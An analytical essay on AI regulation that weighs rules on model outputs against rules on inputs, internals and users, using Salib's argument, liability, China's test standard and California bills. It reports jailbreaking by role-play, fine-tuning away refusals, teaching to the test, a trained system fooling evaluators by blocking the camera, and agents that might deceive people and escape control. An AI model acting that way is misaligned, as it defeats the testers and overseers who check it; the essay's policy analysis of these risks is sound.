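# Regulating what AI models may output, compared with regulating their inputs, internals and users

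## How a model produces its answers, and where law can step in

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation governs how companies build AI systems, what those systems may do and how people may use them. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that state legislators in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The press calls all of these bills "AI legislation", though they may cover subjects as different as faked videos and hiring software.

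Three harms recur in the debate over such laws. A model could help someone with little training produce a dangerous pathogen. It could help an intruder find flaws in a computer system, or write thousands of fraudulent emails. A model used to assess people for jobs, loans or prison sentences could treat one group worse than another without anyone intending it.

People who agree that these harms need a law still disagree about what it should regulate. Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in 2024 that it has to govern what models produce, while others would start with the chips, the data, the model's inner workings or the user. The disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how a model produces an answer.

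### From training data to an answer

The model behind a chatbot consists of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that combines them with input text to produce output text. A large model has billions of weights. The developer (the organisation that makes the model) starts with random values and adjusts them through automated training, which requires a huge collection of text and enough computing power to process it.

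*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes the first round of training as filling in blanks. The developer's software hides a word, the model assigns a probability to each word that might go there, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right word, which is about 0.7 for one chance in two and about 4.6 for one chance in a hundred. After enough of these corrections, the model can do much more than fill in blanks, because predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook takes something that works like a knowledge of chemistry.

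At this point the model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of sample answers and human ratings until it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Wang and colleagues stress that fine-tuning modifies a finished model, and that whoever does it doesn't need to know how the original was made. This matters for law because when a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, a stranger can fine-tune it again and train the refusals away.

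By the time a user types a request, the weights no longer change. The model computes probabilities for the next word, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The result, called the output, can be prose, code, an image, a score, or a command that another program carries out, such as an order to a shop. Small changes in the wording of a request can change the output, as the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum point out in *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), a chapter on general-purpose models.

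Companies that offer a model to the public often add filters. These are separate programs, sometimes small models themselves, that check the request before it reaches the main model, the answer before it reaches the user, or both. A typical filter scores how closely a text resembles, say, instructions for a weapon, and blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Because a filter is separate from the model's weights, it has no effect when someone runs a copy of the model on their own machine.

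People write every rule in ordinary software, so if a tax program computes the wrong tax, a programmer can look for the faulty line and a regulator can in principle read it. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes an experimental hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, which disproportionately recommended men. The bias, by contrast, came from the tool's historical training data, in which male applicants vastly outnumbered female ones, and no one had to write code that preferred men. Wang and colleagues would class the tool as predictive AI, which developers train for one task on examples with known outcomes. A chatbot is generative AI and has no single task, which makes its failures even harder to list in advance.

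Trained models are also less predictable than written rules. *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI*, from the US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), notes that a small amount of carefully chosen noise in the input can swing a model's classification from one extreme to the other. Coglianese and Crum add in their chapter that training is so intricate that no engineer can produce exactly the same model twice.

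### Four targets and seven stages

Law can regulate this process at four points. Rules on inputs concern what goes into making a model, chiefly training data and computing power. Rules on internals concern the model's weights or the computations inside it. Compliance with rules on outputs depends on what the model produces, or on what a tester can get it to produce. Rules on users bind the people and organisations that use a model, or limit the purposes they may use it for.

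Curl and Rozenshtein instead divide the subject by who has to obey the law, in seven stages from the chip maker to the person who uses the finished product. Because the four targets are not sorted by actor, the seven stages match them only roughly.

| Stage | Who is there | Rules that mostly fall there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip designers and manufacturers | Inputs |
| 2 | Cloud providers, which rent out computing power | Inputs |
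| 3 | Data suppliers | Inputs |
| 4 | Model developers | Inputs, internals, outputs |
| 5 | Deployers, which put a model to use in a product or a decision | Outputs, users |
| 6 | Enabling platforms: online shops, gig-work sites, social media | Users, and outputs that people post |
| 7 | End users | Users |

One company can operate at several stages. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and deploys them in its Gemini app.

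Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a flu virus spread more easily between people. Rules on inputs apply long before the question is asked. Export controls may have kept advanced chips from the developer. A cloud provider may have had to identify the customer who rented thousands of chips or, under a proposal that some researchers favour, to wait for a government licence before a very large training run could start. A rule on data might have obliged the developer to leave certain virology papers out of the training data. These rules affect whether a model capable of answering the question exists and who has one, but they don't regulate the question itself.

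A rule on internals would apply once the weights exist. It might require the developer to show that the model holds no usable knowledge of how to enhance a virus. This presupposes that someone can determine this from the weights, which is the aim of interpretability research. A rule on outputs doesn't require examining the weights. Before release, testers ask the model how to enhance a virus, using many different wordings, and the developer is in breach if the model gives a usable answer. The rule can let the developer choose how to prevent that, whether by leaving out data, training the model to refuse or adding a filter.

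The law can also regulate users. The deployer might have to check that the person asking works in a licensed laboratory. If the person gets an answer anyway, they still need materials and equipment, and the law could require online marketplaces to verify buyers of sensitive goods and report suspicious orders, much as banks report suspicious payments. Finally, criminal law applies to the person directly.

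The actors along this chain have different information. A chip maker does not know what the user asks. The deployer can see the words but not the purpose behind them, and the marketplace sees an order but not the conversation that led to it. Purpose matters because the request is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a model able to discuss virology in detail could speed up work on a vaccine or on a weapon. They conclude that rules near the start of the chain are imprecise, since a limit on chips affects medical research as much as weapons work. Rules near the end can be more precise, but someone then has to monitor an enormous number of uses, and the worst users may be anonymous or abroad.

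NAIAC's working group gives a reason to decide which harm to prevent before choosing what to regulate. A tax on energy-intensive computing would suit a government worried about pollution but hamper one worried about inaccurate AI, because finding errors in a model can itself take a lot of computing.

### Three ways to write a rule

Drafters have to choose both what a rule applies to and how to word the duty it imposes. The standard account of how to word the duty comes from Coglianese's work on older industries. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three styles by whether the law intervenes when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear.

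A performance standard sets the required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. American regulators once required packaging for medicines and hazardous household products to pass a test of whether children could open it. Manufacturers met the standard, but with containers that adults also struggled to open. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) uses this case to illustrate tunnel vision, in which a firm meets the one goal in the rule and sacrifices others.

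A design standard, which Coglianese and others also call prescriptive, specifies the method. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, gives the example of a duty to build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel. Such a rule is easy to follow and enforce, but it stays the same when the technology or local conditions change.

Management rules require a firm to make a plan, follow it and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer's main example is food safety. American meat inspectors used to rely on the look and smell of carcasses, which do not reveal microbes. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to analyse the hazards at every step, identify the points where they can control each hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and document all of this. The processor chooses the limits. Inspectors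 may read the plan and the records and take samples, but the processor needs no approval before it starts.

Coglianese and Lazer use "outputs" for everything a firm's activity yields, including both the products it sells and its effects on society, such as pollution or safe workplaces. A performance standard, in their sense, sets a requirement for the effects on society. A model's output is only what it produces in response to a request, so a rule on a model's outputs is not necessarily a performance standard. It can be one, for example if the law caps the share of test requests for pathogen help that may succeed. It can also prescribe the answer itself. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum imagine a rule that a chatbot must respond with details of a crisis hotline when a user asks how to harm themselves. A duty to have a plan for finding dangerous outputs is a borderline case,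 because the firm breaks it by neglecting the plan, whatever the model produces.

Coglianese and Crum think design standards are unworkable for general-purpose models, because no regulator can foresee the uses well enough to dictate how the models are built. In their view, performance standards work where the task is narrow. An AI-assisted brake, for example, can be given the same test as any other brake. No single test like this can cover everything a general-purpose model does. A model that takes orders in a restaurant may also have to answer a customer's question about a life-threatening allergy, which a standard for taking orders would not cover. Coglianese and Crum therefore rely mainly on management rules, with narrower rules for well-specified dangers.

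Their evidence comes from studies outside AI, which found less toxic air pollution in states with laws on pollution-prevention planning, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food-safety rules. These results are encouraging, but both harms happen often enough to count, unlike an engineered pandemic. The National Academies committee whose findings Coglianese presented in 2019 warned that regulators of rare disasters struggle to tell whether their rules reduce the risk at all. The committee also found little systematic evidence for the supposed advantages of any regulatory style, and noted that a performance standard gives a firm no extra freedom when only one method can meet it.

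### Before the harm and after it

All of these rules can apply before anyone gets hurt, an approach lawyers call *ex ante*. Licences and tests before release are examples. The law can also act after a harm, or *ex post*, by making whoever caused it pay. It usually does this through tort liability, under which an injured person sues for compensation. Liability also works partly in advance, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

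Waiting until harm has occurred has an advantage when nobody can predict what will go wrong, because a court can hold a developer liable without any official having foreseen whether the fault would lie in the data, the design or the training. But as Coglianese and Crum note in their chapter, a claimant may have to establish whether the developer, the source of the data, the firm that adapted the model or the user was at fault. Legal tests based on what a reasonable person could foresee are also hard to apply to a system whose behaviour surprises its own makers.

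Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the choice between prevention and liability depends largely on the harm. Prevention is worth more when the damage is irreversible or too fast for anyone to respond to, as with an attack on a power grid. A biased lending system does its damage slowly, which leaves time to notice and correct it. Developers initially pay for prevention and usually pass the cost on to their customers. Under liability, victims bear the loss until a court decides otherwise, and people with small losses or no lawyer may never recover anything.

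Liability also depends on the defendant being able to pay. The damages from a pandemic would exhaust any company's assets, so the threat of liability deters less than it should. Curl and Rozenshtein mention compulsory insurance and an industry-wide compensation fund as possible remedies, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents.

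## The argument that safety law must govern outputs

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, a long article about free speech, Salib mainly argues that the US Constitution allows rules on AI outputs. This matters most if lawmakers cannot make AI safe without such rules, so he first spends a few pages arguing that they can't. The harms he considers include biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, mass deception, discrimination, and damage by AI agents pursuing goals nobody intended.

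He does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

The first premise is that each of these harms results directly from a class of outputs. For a biological attack, the outputs are genetic sequences or instructions for synthesis. For a cyberattack, they are lists of vulnerabilities, code that exploits them, or messages that trick staff into giving access.

Premise 2: The best protection is a model that is unable to produce those outputs.

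Premise 3: As capable models spread, regulating the bad actors who may use them becomes harder.

The fourth premise is that nobody can write a law that requires safe weights, because models learn their own rules in training and people cannot read the result.

Premise 5: Nobody can write a rule on the choice of training data that guarantees a safe model.

Safety law therefore has to let developers train a model until it can produce outputs, have someone test those outputs for danger, and attach legal consequences to the results.

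Salib uses Premises 1 to 3 to argue that the law should make the model safe instead of pursuing the people who misuse it. In Premises 4 and 5, he explains why a regulator can't do that by dictating the weights or the data. Regulators can specify which rules programmers must write into ordinary software, but nobody writes the rules of a language model. A regulator can inspect the weights, but even GPT-3, an older and smaller model, has hundreds of billions of them, and reading them does little to help predict what the model will do. Developers also want a model that can answer questions on any topic, including topics they know nothing about, so they could not list its answers in advance even in principle.

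Most of the premises are empirical, so evidence could overturn them. Premise 3 is a forecast about enforcement. Premise 4 depends on the state of interpretability research, and Salib limits it to what people can "currently" do. Premise 5 is hard to dispute as he words it, because a guarantee is such a demanding standard, but how far a data rule can reduce the risk is an open factual question. Premise 2 is partly a judgement about costs and alternatives and partly a claim about what is technically possible.

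Premise 1 is nearly true by definition for weapons advice. It is less obvious for discrimination, which Salib describes as a model professing racist attitudes and acting on them. Amazon's hiring tool stated no such attitudes, and any one of its scores might have looked reasonable, because the harm showed only across many applicants. Salib's argument can accommodate this. He suggests later in the article that regulators might require AI decisions to be fair and accurate in a range of respects, which a tester can check on a large batch of decisions.

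### What happens when a model fails

Salib leaves the details to legislators but sketches a range of consequences. If a model regularly produced highly dangerous outputs, the law could forbid its release or even require the developer to destroy it. If a model only occasionally produced mildly dangerous outputs, the developer might be liable for each one. For example, if GPT-6, still hypothetical when he wrote, produced the formula for a new chemical weapon, the law might block its release until OpenAI had done more safety work. The same rule need not stop OpenAI from posting the formula on its own website, because it would apply only to the model's outputs.

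SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, suggests how a statute might govern outputs for safety. It would have covered models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and others of equal ability. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) explains that developers would have had to either certify that they had reasonably excluded the possibility of extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons that cause mass casualties, or take precautions against users exploiting those capabilities. The essay describes a hypothetical test under the bill in which experts try to coax a model into designing a new bioweapon. If they succeed, the developer must add controls that stop such requests or shelve the model until safety techniques improve. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody has tried this scheme.

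Salib would extend penalties beyond the worst outputs to a "buffer zone" of less dangerous ones. He thinks the law may have to respond when a model explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, though both are far less dangerous than VX, a nerve agent and one of the most toxic chemical weapons. His reason is jailbreaking, the use of clever wording to get round a model's safety training. A model that refuses to help with a crime may comply when the user asks it to play the part of a criminal. OpenAI did extensive safety work on GPT-4 before releasing it, but users quickly found ways round it. If a model in the laboratory refuses every request about VX but explains how to make tear gas, its training probably has holes, and millions of people can look for them after release.

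Some invented numbers show why such a margin could help. Suppose a model outputs a VX recipe in one of every 100,000 jailbreak attempts. Testers who make 10,000 attempts have about a 90% chance of seeing no VX recipe (0.99999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.905). After release, ten million attempts would produce about a hundred. But if the same weakness lets a tear gas recipe through once in every thousand attempts, the testers will see about ten and know they have a problem. The inference works only if the two failures have a common cause. A model might explain rat poison because its developer saw no reason to stop it, and then the answer is little evidence of whether the model would output a VX recipe.

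The margin also denies legitimate users some answers, and it's not entirely clear how wide Salib wants it to be. He later advises regulators to leave chemistry in general alone and concentrate on material help with especially dangerous compounds, a description that hardly fits rat poison. He could reconcile the two positions by matching the consequences to the danger, with a modest payment or further testing for tear gas and a ban on release for VX. Courts would probably scrutinize a wide margin more closely if they treated outputs as protected speech, which is one reason he argues against treating them that way.

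### Why liability is not enough

Salib would still allow lawsuits after harm occurs, since they can deter small and moderate harms efficiently. For catastrophes, he shares Curl and Rozenshtein's worry that the developer could not pay. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. The second option adds $40 billion in expected damage. But under strict liability, where the developer pays whether or not it was careless, either accident would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule, where it pays only if it was careless, works somewhat better because extra care may persuade a jury that it isn't liable.

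Ramakrishnan adds two problems that don't depend only on the size of the harm. Developers are best placed to understand the risks of their own models, but those who fear lawsuits have a reason not to investigate or disclose them. A company already facing a ruinous claim may also take bigger gambles in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Gabriel Weil, whom Salib cites, disputes that liability must fall short, arguing that legislators and courts could modify tort law to deal with catastrophic risks. If Salib is right, the law should act before the harm, but licences for chips or checks on users also do that. Ramakrishnan ultimately calls for a legal duty on developers to investigate and reduce risks, with independent parties empowered to check that they do it properly, which is compatible with a rule on outputs but distinct from one.

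### Necessary, or only the most effective?

Salib states his conclusion at three different strengths. In the abstract, he describes limits on outputs as a matter of "technical necessity". In the argument, he calls preventing bad outputs "the best way" to avoid a catastrophe and other strategies "second-best, at best". He concludes that safety laws will be multifaceted but will almost certainly have to include rules on outputs. His premises don't support all three claims equally well.

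Salib argues by elimination, finding a fault in rules on users, on weights and on data, each taken alone. But measures that are inadequate alone can be adequate together. Suppose a law requires developers to leave certain virology papers out of the training data, deployers to check who is asking, and suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. If one attacker in ten could get past each barrier, and the barriers failed independently, one in a thousand would get past all three. In practice more would, because someone skilled enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the next. Even so, the weakness of each barrier alone doesn't establish that the law must also govern outputs.

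Salib's best reply is that rules on outputs can address every harm on his list. Taking critical systems off the internet, he notes, would reduce the damage from AI-assisted hacking but do little about bioterrorism. This breadth is a good reason to think output rules effective, and perhaps cheaper than a separate defence for each danger, but it doesn't make them indispensable against any particular danger.

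Premise 3 also applies more widely than Salib allows. If capable models spread so far that the law can't keep up with their users, it may also have trouble keeping up with their developers, some of whom will be abroad or will publish their weights and have no further involvement. He can answer that few companies build the most powerful models and that most of the leading ones are American. That is true at the frontier, but it becomes less true of models at any given level of danger as they become cheaper to build.

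He doesn't consider two other options. Coglianese and Crum would rely mainly on management rules, partly because they doubt that regulators can say which outputs they want to prevent. The worrying outputs may be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. Management rules could require a developer to carry out red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to let officials see its records. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who volunteer. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Both schemes regulate how a company behaves, so a company could break the rules even if its model produced nothing dangerous.

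Salib has a stronger reply here. Whatever a developer does to its data, training or procedures, somebody has to check whether it worked, and as long as nobody can interpret the weights, the obvious way is to look at what the model produces. A company could follow an excellent plan and still end up with a model that explains how to make a nerve agent. If the regulator can do nothing about that, the plan has achieved little, and if the regulator can block the release, the scheme includes a rule on outputs. This is a convincing case that safety law needs *tests* of outputs. It is not quite a case for *rules* on outputs, because a law could require the tests, make the developer publish the results and let the developer decide whether to release the model. That might be acceptable when the risk is a rude chatbot, but it seems a poor way to handle a risk of mass death.

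### The demand for a guarantee

Salib rejects data rules in premise 5 because they cannot guarantee a safe model, but output rules fail by that standard too. He writes that there is no known way to ensure that an AI system produces only desirable outputs, and he thinks fine-tuning on human ratings only makes the worst outputs less common. Lawfare's essay also concedes that no reliable method exists to stop users from circumventing safeguards. If a large reduction in risk is enough, data rules could also qualify, and Salib would need to compare the costs and effects of the two approaches, which he doesn't do.

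He could answer that a developer can obey a data rule to the letter, leave out every listed paper, and still have a dangerous model that it may lawfully sell. Coglianese and Crum describe a similar problem in discrimination. If the law bans race as a variable, a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes that correlate with race. An output rule makes the dangerous output itself a breach, so obeying the law means avoiding the danger, at least where someone detects the output. That doesn't ensure that models are safe, but it is a real advantage over data rules. It's a reason not to rely on data rules alone, though hardly a reason to do without them.

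If no developer can reliably prevent a forbidden output, a strict output rule would in effect ban the release of any model capable of it until someone finds a way to prevent it. Salib would presumably accept that for the most dangerous capabilities, since he wants the law to forbid unsafe releases. But a government that expected this result could also limit the computing power available for training, which would save developers the expense of building models they can't release.

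### What passing a test establishes

Premise 2 requires models to be "simply unable" to produce dangerous outputs, and no test of outputs can establish that. A single recipe for a nerve agent proves that a model can produce one, but ten thousand refusals show only that it didn't on those occasions. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent attempts to elicit a recipe all end in refusal, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Ten thousand refusals are therefore compatible with about one success in every 3,300 attempts. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because attackers look for wordings the testers missed, rather than choosing wordings at random, and then share them.

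Moreover, a model that has learned to refuse still contains the knowledge, and further training can bring it out. Salib makes a related point about ChemCrow, a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to chemistry databases. Its creators proposed a module to censor dangerous answers, but he thinks malicious actors could easily build the same system without the module. A model that had never learned the relevant chemistry would be much closer to his ideal. Taken literally, Premise 2 therefore points towards rules on training data, the approach dismissed in Premise 5.

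Salib could reply that an output rule already allows for this. Testers could try to retrain the model as part of the test, and developers would be free to leave out data if that were the only way to pass. He could also soften "unable" to something like SB 1047's standard, under which a developer must reasonably exclude the possibility. The safety margin suggests that he already has a softer standard in mind, since regulators would not need a margin if a test could prove inability. His argument still works under a softer standard, but the alternatives also remain viable, because they no longer have to be perfect either.

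### The comparison with car emissions

Salib also has an argument for output rules that doesn't depend on ruling out the alternatives. He argues that since nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, the law should give companies a reason to find out. When he wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI were spending substantial sums on safety, but voluntarily. A company that bears only part of the cost of an accident will usually spend less on preventing it than society would want. It has a much stronger reason to invest in safety if it can't release a model until the model passes a test. Salib compares this with emissions standards, which can push carmakers towards greater efficiency without tying them to one technology. A law that prescribed today's training methods would lock in methods he considers inadequate.

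The comparison with engine makers is awkward because they have also used their ingenuity to pass emissions tests without meeting the limits on the road. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, recounts two cases. In the 1990s, manufacturers of heavy diesel engines programmed them to meet the US limits at the speeds and torques used in the official test. After extended driving on the open road, the engines switched to a fuel-saving mode, and they emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. By one estimate, this pollution may have contributed to over 4,100 premature deaths. Volkswagen later did much the same for nearly seven years. Its cars passed in the laboratory but emitted more than 40 times the permitted level on the road.

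AI developers could do something similar without intending to cheat. Once they know what testers tend to ask, they can train a model to refuse those questions and improve little else. The Regulatory Review calls this "teaching to the test", meaning that a firm satisfies the letter of a standard but not its purpose. Salib could reply that regulators can keep the questions secret and change them often, and that his safety margin would catch some models that had learned only the expected refusals. He also allows for liability per output, which could continue after release. Volkswagen passed its laboratory tests and still faced a $14.7 billion judgment, but only after someone measured its cars' emissions on the road.

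The diesel engines changed their behaviour because engineers had programmed them to. An AI system can learn similar behaviour in training. Salib mentions a system that developers tried to teach to grasp a ball. It learned instead to place its hand between the ball and the camera, so that the people evaluating it thought it had succeeded. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, extend this worry to agents that plan over long periods to achieve a goal. They think such an agent may achieve more by deceiving people and escaping their control, so tests are unlikely to reveal the danger if the agent is sufficiently capable. They conclude that the law should forbid developers to build such agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

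This is hard for Salib to dismiss, because AI that escapes human control is one of the harms he wants output rules to prevent. He could say that regulators would still need tests to judge which agents are capable enough to forbid, and that a multifaceted law could also limit building them. But he would have to accept that, for these agents, a rule on inputs comes before a test of outputs.

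## What a rule on outputs can require

Salib leaves the details of an output rule to legislators, who would first have to define "output." In a statute, the word can mean one answer given to one user. It can also mean anything testers can get a model to produce, even if no user ever asks for it, or a pattern across many answers, such as the share that contain an error.

Whether a model complies can depend on whether the rule covers single answers, what testers can elicit, or the overall rate of harmless answers. Suppose testers ask a model for a nerve agent recipe 10,000 times and it refuses every time but one. Under a ban on single harmful answers, the developer has committed at most one breach, and perhaps none, since the recipe never left the laboratory. Under a rule about what testers can elicit, the model fails, because one usable recipe is enough. Under a rule that 99% of answers must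 be harmless, it passes with 99.99%. With a hiring tool like Amazon's, a court could find fault only under a rule that covers the pattern across applicants, because no single result shows the problem.

Rules about what testers can elicit from a model take the most care to draft, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. A statute has to specify how many attempts they get, whether the filters are on and whether they may fine-tune the model. The fair test depends on whether the company publishes the weights. Testing with the filters on is realistic if the company keeps the weights to itself, because users can't turn the filters off. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the filters and retrain the model, so a test that forbids retraining is too easy to pass.

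### Bans on particular answers

The simplest output rule lists forbidden content. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, for example, forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, among many other things. The United States has no such general list for chatbots, but its export control law may have a similar effect for weapons technology.

Two sets of American regulations, one for defence and one for dual-use technology, limit the technical information that people may send abroad. Both also treat giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, points out that a foreign adversary could benefit from a model without stealing its weights. A user in a restricted country could ask a public model to write code for a missile guidance system, and today's most capable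 models can probably generate information that both sets of regulations control.

Whether information is export-controlled depends on its subject and its uses, regardless of who or what wrote it. A company whose chatbot gives a foreign user a controlled design may therefore have exported it without a licence, even though no employee saw it. How courts would handle such a case is unsettled, because the drafters of the rules had individual transfers in mind, such as an engineer emailing a drawing. The engineer can check the drawing and the address before sending it, whereas the chatbot's operator would have to classify millions of new texts as they appear, often without knowing the reader's nationality.

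This is also partly a rule on users, since the same answer can be lawful to give to an American engineer and unlawful to give to a foreign one. Both sets of regulations exempt information that is already public, which matters a great deal for a model trained mostly on the open internet.

### Liability for each answer

A law can also allow an output and impose liability afterwards for the harm it causes. Courts already do this under ordinary law, without a statute on AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and awarded the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

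In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in 2025 that a false answer from ChatGPT was not enough by itself to make OpenAI liable. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim, and partly because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless.

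Salib suggests charging developers for each mildly dangerous output. This would go further than either case, since nobody would have to prove an injury. It would also reward every improvement, because a developer that halved its rate of bad answers would halve its bill, whereas a pass mark gives it no reason to improve once it has passed.

Harmful answers are hard to find. A user who wants a recipe for tear gas and gets one has no reason to complain, unlike the airline's passenger, who had lost money. Officials would therefore depend on the developer's own records, and Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for problems would apply here too. If only one in ten harmful answers were found, the payment for each would have to be ten times the harm to give developers the same incentive as if all were found, and that would discourage looking even more.

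### Required pass rates

A rule can set a pass rate, which allows some bad answers but limits how many. The most detailed example is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services offered to the public that took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion and obscenity, and nine concern discrimination. Most of the rest cover commercial wrongs and violations of other people's rights, and the last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medicine.

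To test a model, assessors need a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 types, and somebody must update the bank every month. There are two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The main figures are these:

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
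| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items for each kind, such as text or images | 96% clean |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each kind | 98% clean |

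The limit on refusals is a sensible precaution, because without it a developer could pass by training the model to refuse anything sensitive. That would show the same narrow focus on one goal as with child-resistant packaging. The questions that a model should answer include ones on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer would be most tempted to make it refuse.

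The 90% pass mark, which allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, is less lax than it looks. The questions all concern sensitive subjects, so the result is a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use. The standard also tests the model's raw answers, before any filter has removed the worst of them.

A bigger weakness is that each pass mark covers all types of risk combined. The question bank needs only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism out of 2,000, so a model that failed all of them and answered the rest perfectly would score about 97.5%. The bank of questions to refuse needs only 20 on terrorism out of 500, so the same model would refuse about 96% of that bank and probably pass there too. A regulator worried about one rare and terrible output would have to set a separate pass mark for it. China's standard does not do this for biological weapons or hacking. Neither is listed by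 name among its 31 types of risk, though "endangering national security" might cover both.

The Chinese standard regulates both data and outputs, which Salib treats as rival approaches. A provider must not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The standard also covers internals and users. The provider must regularly inspect the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour) and should suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

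It is harder to say how much of this happens. The standard is formally only recommended, but officials can draw on it when deciding whether to register a service. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates such documents, thinks the standards mainly reflect the leadership's fear of content the Communist Party finds objectionable (CSET 2025). It also doubts that companies will follow them closely while rushing to develop new models.

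### What 2,000 clean answers prove

Suppose a stricter country tolerated no bad answers in a test of 2,000 prompts, and a model passed. If the prompts are a random sample of what users ask, a model with failure rate *p* gives 2,000 good answers with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/2,000, which gives the earlier rule of thumb. So passing the test supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.15%.

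That is a good result for a customer service chatbot. But a popular model may receive a million similar requests in a short time, and a rate of 0.15% would mean 1,500 bad answers. If the developer had to pay $1,000 for each, it would owe up to $1.5 million even though the test found no bad answers. If each bad answer were a usable weapon recipe, the test would provide almost no useful assurance. To support a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million answers in a row without a bad one.

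The calculation fails when users search for prompts that work instead of asking at random. Say one user finds a wording that succeeds half the time and posts it online, and 1% of the next million requests copy it. Those 10,000 requests yield about 5,000 bad answers, more than three times the supposed limit, although the model hasn't changed. A bigger random sample wouldn't help much, because it would be unlikely to include that wording. Testers have to search for it as an attacker would, so the result depends on their skill as well as the model's safety.

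### Making release depend on a test

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have regulated what a model can be made to do. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling mass casualties or comparable damage. A developer could have broken this rule before any member of the public used the model.

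The idea returned in Congress in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. It would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Department of Energy would run the programme, which would cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Congress has not passed the bill.

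The laws that passed require less. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must assess and plan for such risks, but the definition doesn't itself forbid a model that poses one.

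New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The legislature's original version would have banned the deployment of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though by criteria they set themselves. In the copyright chapter, they promise to adopt safeguards against answers that unlawfully reproduce protected training material, which is closer to an ordinary output rule.

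These three instruments mostly regulate plans and paperwork, which makes them management rules in Coglianese and Lazer's terms. They can still limit outputs indirectly. If a developer commits in its framework not to release a model able to help a novice make a pathogen, SB 53 obliges it to keep that commitment, which gives the limit some legal force. But the developer wrote the limit and can rewrite it, and a developer that commits to little in its framework is bound by few such limits.

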